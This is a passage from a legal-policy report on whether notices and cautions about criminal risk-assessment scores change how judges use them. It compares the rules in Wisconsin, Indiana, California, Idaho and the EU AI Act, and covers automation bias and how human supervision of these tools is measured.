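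Warnings therefore fail only partly because they are general. New Jersey's specific instruction did not make jurors more selective, while a general disclaimer may have made people more selective on logic questions. A better explanation is that people become more selective when they can check the advice against something in front of them, such as the question, a cited source or the way police ran a line-up. But being able to check is not enough, because the New Jersey jurors had such facts and did not use them. The slides may have worked because they taught people how to check.

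A judge can check the facts that went into a forecast, but not the forecast itself. A notice could direct the judge to those facts and give the tool's error rates for similar defendants. This would help with wrong or misleading facts, but not with errors in how the software weights them.

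## What the law expects notices to achieve

A notice can be useful even if it doesn't change the judge's decision. A defence lawyer may learn from it that nobody has tested the tool locally and use that to contest the defendant's score, and an appeal court may ask how the trial judge dealt with a known weakness. Lawmakers can therefore have reasons to require a notice besides changing decisions, but the experiments on warnings tested only whether decisions changed.

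### Contesting a score when the formula is secret

Contesting a score could help judges separate bad scores from good ones, which general cautions have not done in experiments. A defendant usually disputes a score for a specific reason, such as a probation officer counting the same arrest twice. If the judge accepts the correction, he or she can rely less on that score without discounting other defendants' accurate scores.

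This only works for some errors. Defendants have no reason to dispute a score that is too low, so prosecutors have to do it. Lawyers can find mistakes in the facts much more easily than mistakes in the forecast. In New York, 46 of every 100 people whom COMPAS labelled high risk had no new arrest, and their files may have contained no factual mistakes.

Loomis's case is a hard test for this defence of notices, because the developer kept the scoring method secret. Suppose a tool adds 3 points for unstable housing and labels everyone with 20 points or more as high risk. If a defendant with 21 points proves that their housing was wrongly recorded as unstable, their score drops to 18 and they are no longer labelled high risk. If the points are secret, the defendant's lawyer can prove that the record is wrong but cannot show that correcting it would change the label.

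The defence learns from the Wisconsin warning that the weights are secret, but still cannot examine them. A lawyer can quote the other cautions, such as the lack of a Wisconsin validation study, but they apply equally to every defendant, so they do not show that a particular score is wrong. The court could have helped defendants without publishing the formula, for example by letting them have the software rerun with corrected answers.

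The warning helps even less on appeal, because judges do not have to respond to the cautions. It can also hurt the defendant, because a later court could assume that any judge who received the notice knew the tool's limits. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin assumed this of the judge who received the shorter caution in Loomis's report.

### Indiana: scores without a notice

In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), six years before the Loomis ruling, the Indiana Supreme Court approved the use of risk scores at sentencing and required no warning. The defendant, a 20-year-old, had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender, a status that adds years to a sentence. Probation staff had scored him at 41, in the high-risk category, on the LSI-R, a questionnaire about criminal history, work, family and attitudes. The trial judge mentioned the high score and imposed six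 years, with two suspended.

The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance, and that scores are not meant to determine the total length of a sentence. Judges may use them to decide how someone serves a sentence, including whether to suspend part of it. This limit is about as hard to apply as Wisconsin's, because suspending part of a sentence also changes how long someone spends in prison. In this case, a third of the sentence was suspended.

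The rule can also work against defendants with low scores. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) summarises a case decided the same day as *Malenchik*, in which a man convicted of child molesting complained that the trial judge had not counted his relatively low score in his favour. Under *Malenchik*, a low score is not a mitigating circumstance, but a defendant can still cite it when asking for a suspended sentence.

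Indiana's approach assumes that judges will give a score the right weight without help. The court repeated its earlier presumption that trial judges know the law and base their decisions only on proper evidence. Experiments by Wistrich and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because information influenced judges who had themselves ruled it inadmissible. The court quoted a useful caution from the LSI-R manual, that the tool "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty", but did not require probation officers to pass it on to judges.

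The court decided for itself whether the LSI-R was accurate instead of leaving that to trial judges. Based on published research, it found the tool reliable enough for sentencing. It cited one contrary study, done for Pennsylvania's parole board, but did not discuss it.

Malenchik also complained that defence lawyers do not receive the scoring sheets before the hearing. The court replied that defendants see the results in the presentence report and can present contrary evidence or challenge how the officer carried out the assessment. Challenging the assessment is difficult because many LSI-R answers are matters of opinion. For instance, the officer must decide whether someone has "some room for improvement" or "a very clear and strong need for improvement". A lawyer without the sheets would struggle to know which ratings to dispute.

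The appeal shows how little information a reviewing court may have about how a judge used a score. The hearing transcript lacked punctuation, so the justices could not tell whether the trial judge had called the risk of reoffending "quite high" because of the scores or had mentioned the scores only when planning treatment. They upheld the sentence because other facts, such as the criminal record, clearly supported it. If a rule had required the judge to explain in writing how the scores were used, the justices would have known.

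### California: cautions as questions

California borrowed Wisconsin's cautions and rephrased most of them as questions. Under California Courts' *Standard 4.35. Court use of risk/needs assessments at sentencing* (2025), in force since 2018, a judge who uses a score should consider whether the developer has kept the weights secret, whether research has raised doubts about fairness by gender, race or ethnicity, and whether anyone has validated the tool on a relevant population. Unlike part of the Wisconsin warning, these questions do not go out of date when someone completes a new study.

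However, the standard calls for judges to consider only the limits that the probation report or a lawyer has raised. If neither mentions that a tool lacks a validation study, the judge may never hear about it. The standard also mostly uses "should" where Wisconsin's court used "must", so a defendant whose judge ignored it would probably have a weak appeal.

The committee's comments on the standard are more helpful than the Wisconsin warning because they explain what a score means. A "high risk" drug offender, for example, may be very likely to use drugs again but unlikely to commit a violent felony. The comments also point out that people with medium and high scores may benefit most from supervision and treatment in the community. A judge who knows this could treat a high score as a reason for probation instead of prison.

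California assumes that lawyers will raise a tool's weaknesses and that judges will then adjust for them. Its committee supports this by quoting the Wisconsin court's untested prediction that cautions would help judges. The committee recommends training for judges but does not ask anyone to study whether the training or the cautions change sentences.

### Idaho: open formulas and regular validation

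Idaho's rules depend less on how judges react to warnings. In 2019, Idaho became the first US state to pass a law specifically on the transparency of pretrial risk tools, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). The statute, published in Counsel Stack's *Idaho Code § 19-1910*, opens the data and documents behind a tool to public inspection, auditing and testing. Defendants can review the calculations behind their own scores, and developers cannot use trade secrecy to stop them.

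With these rights, a defendant could check whether a mistake about housing had changed the label. But the statute covers only pretrial tools, so it would not have helped someone in Loomis's position, whose score the court considered at sentencing. The information also helps only if somebody uses it. A public defender with a few minutes before a bail hearing cannot analyse a data set, but a researcher could analyse it once and publish the results for every lawyer in the state.

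The Idaho Legislature's original bill, *H0118* (2019), would have banned pretrial algorithms until they were shown to be free of bias against legally protected groups, and would have required a public validation report. Its sponsor writes in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that it would also have opened the source code to researchers and the public. The final law kept the disclosure rules but dropped the requirement to show first that the algorithms were free of bias.

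The Idaho Supreme Court later limited judges to considering tools it has approved, currently the PSA and a tool from Virginia (*In re: Approval of Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Tools*, 2024). Judges may keep using these tools only if the tools are validated locally by the start of 2030 and every five years after that.

Idaho's order is stronger than Wisconsin's instruction to update its warning regularly, because a tool that misses the deadline loses its approval. But the order does not name anyone to do the studies or specify how accurate a tool must be to pass. Until 2030, Idaho judges can also use scores without any local evidence and without a notice that it is missing.

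### How the EU AI Act treats reoffending tools

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on providers, which develop AI systems or put their name on them, and deployers, which use them. It bans systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not cover a tool that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about criminal activity. The Act allows such tools but classes them as high-risk, which brings extra duties.

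Two entries in the Act's list of high-risk uses matter for courts (Springlex, *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*, 2024). The first covers tools that law enforcement authorities, or others on their behalf, use to assess the risk of reoffending. The second covers tools that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. A score that a probation service prepares for a judge probably falls under the first entry, and *Probation services in light of the European Artificial Intelligence AI Act* (2024), a Dutch working paper, discusses probation tools in those terms.

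The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor or preparatory work, and a probation service might argue that its score merely prepares the judge's decision. In guidance on law enforcement uses, the European Commission rejects this argument for tools that assess individuals, because they involve profiling. However, the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so a checklist that a clerk can add up on paper, such as the PSA, might not count as AI.

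For tools that do count, the Act requires much more specific information than Wisconsin does. Article 13 of the amended Act (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) requires the provider to write instructions for the deployer. These must state the tool's accuracy, how the provider measured it, and the known circumstances that could lower it or put people's rights at risk. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the tool works for specific groups.

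But the judge may never see the instructions. If a probation service runs the tool and passes on only a score and a recommendation, the service is the deployer, and a probation officer is likely to oversee the tool. The Wisconsin warning is vague, but it does reach the judge.

Article 13 does not give the defendant a right to receive the instructions either. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them. Such an explanation is close to what Justice Abrahamson wanted from Wisconsin judges, and it would help defendants both contest assessments and appeal. However, the right concerns decisions that the deployer makes, so it may not apply when a probation service uses the tool and a judge makes the decision.

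### When the European duties apply

As of December 2026, the duties on instructions and oversight do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date.

| Date | What applies to reoffending tools |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits |
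| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for new tools, and for older tools whose design changes significantly from then on |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for unchanged older tools intended for public authorities |

Defendants probably cannot use Article 86 before December 2027. The amendment did not postpone the article itself, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not take effect until then.

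The later deadline for unchanged tools gives providers a reason to leave flawed tools alone. A provider that significantly redesigns a tool in 2028 must meet all the duties immediately, while one that doesn't has until August 2030. Courts could therefore keep using older tools for longer, without the instructions that would reveal their weaknesses.

The main official reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Providers therefore have little official detail on what good instructions or oversight would look like.

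Some critics doubt that the extra time will help. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and leave excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. For reoffending tools, the vagueness of the demands may be a bigger problem than their number, and the duty about automation bias is the best example.

### Awareness as a legal standard

Article 14 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that helps the people overseeing it understand its limits and enables them "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on its output automatically or too much. The Act does not require that they rely on the output less, or more accurately.

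*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of this wording, questions whether anyone can enforce it. The duty falls mainly on the provider, but automation bias is partly caused by the setting in which people work. A developer can put a reminder on every screen, but only the court can give a busy judge more time for each hearing. The paper considers whether the law should regulate the risk of over-reliance directly instead of requiring awareness of it. It also proposes that the technical standards draw on research into how people use AI.

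Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether a provider had complied, because overseers might be able to define automation bias and still follow bad advice. In the 2021 experiment, the Wisconsin warning changed people's estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions, so it could have passed a test of awareness without helping defendants.

There is still a reasonable case for the standard. Nobody knows how much a judge should rely on a score in a given case, so a law could hardly require the right amount. But an inspector can check whether a provider clearly explained the tool's limits and supplied training material. Article 14 also requires more than awareness, since overseers must be able to interpret the output and to disregard or override it.

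Lawmakers faced a similar choice over staff training, and in 2026 they chose to require effort rather than results. The EU's AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The amended version requires them only to take measures that support this understanding, not to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy". Lawmakers made the change to ease the burden on businesses, especially small ones, but the weaker duty also applies to public bodies.

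*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, finds that people sometimes accept an algorithm's output too readily and sometimes reject it too readily. The AI Act's wording about awareness covers only the first error. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so a reminder about over-reliance would not have addressed their mistake.

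### The French work on human supervision

The German company SCHUFA gave banks credit scores, and bank employees formally decided each loan. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the score itself amounted to an automated decision. According to Barot, the court looked at what employees did rather than what they knew, and their involvement was not meaningful because they systematically followed the score.

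A similar test for risk tools would measure how often judges depart from the score or recommendation. This is easier to check than awareness, at least for tools that make a recommendation, but it measures good judgement poorly. A judge could fail by agreeing with an accurate tool after careful thought, or pass by rejecting every fifth recommendation at random, which would make decisions worse if the tool was usually right.

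French law is stricter with courts. Barot notes that it prohibits judicial decisions based on automated processing. But a judge who reads a score along with the rest of the file may not be basing the decision on it, so "based on" could be as hard to apply in France as "determinative" is in Wisconsin.

The review is not binding, but it explains more fully than the AI Act why people fail to supervise algorithms well. Numerical scores are hard to check because a person would usually have to repeat the reasoning that produced them. People with very little time tend to follow the algorithm. The risk of blame also discourages people from departing from the tool, since they may have to answer for the result alone.

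Barot therefore wants developers to disclose a tool's known limits, the tests they ran, its margins of error and the tasks it does worse on. The review also describes training in which people practise on selected examples of a tool's successes and failures. In one study, this training helped people decide when to hand a question to the software, but they could check its answers against a passage of text, and judges have no similar way to check a forecast of reoffending.

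Another arrangement is for the person and the tool to judge a case separately and for a third party to settle any disagreement, ideally without knowing which judgment was the tool's. This would add a lot of work for a busy court, since even a fairly accurate tool often disagrees with people. In the 2019 experiment, lay people's first predictions differed from the tool's in 28 percent of cases.

Barot concludes that the organisation using a tool and the tool's designer must share responsibility for decisions made with it. If the law gives judges more freedom to depart from a score, it also exposes them to more blame when they do, and a notice does not change that exposure.

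### What anyone has to measure

The legal models differ in whom they rely on, but none expressly requires anyone to measure how a notice or a tool affects decisions.

| Model | Who must act | Main assumption about behaviour | What someone must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Writers of presentence reports | Judges who read cautions will weigh scores better | Nothing, though the court expects updates |
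| Indiana | Judges | Judges will give scores the right weight unaided | Nothing |
| California | Judges, once someone raises a limit | Lawyers will raise limits and judges will adjust | Accuracy, as a recommendation |
| Idaho, before trial | Developers and courts | Outsiders will inspect tools and defendants will contest scores | Local accuracy, every five years |
| EU, from December 2027 | Providers and deployers | Informed overseers will notice errors and step in | Accuracy, and the tool's performance in use |

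Voluntary US guidance has the same gap. *Advancing Fairness and Transparency* (2022), from the CSG Justice Center, a policy organisation, advises agencies to evaluate their tools locally, meet minimum performance standards and keep improving how staff use them. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* calls for independent validation and for defence lawyers to have a chance to inspect and challenge the tools. It also calls for scores to state the chance of success, so that a 20 percent risk of rearrest would appear as an 80 percent chance of avoiding rearrest. This might well change how judges react, but the effect would need testing.

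Validation cannot replace such a test, because its result would be the same whether judges followed every score or ignored them all. Researchers in Dane County found that the PSA changed about one bail decision in eighteen, which they could learn only by withholding it in a random half of cases. Green proposes that agencies show evidence of effective oversight before they adopt a tool, which would require a test more like Dane County's than a validation study.

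Providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor how their products perform in use, and the European Commission must publish guidance on this, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use the template to ask providers what share of decisions depart from the tool and what happened in those cases. Providers would need the courts' help, because the courts hold the records and only they could show a notice to some judges and not to others.
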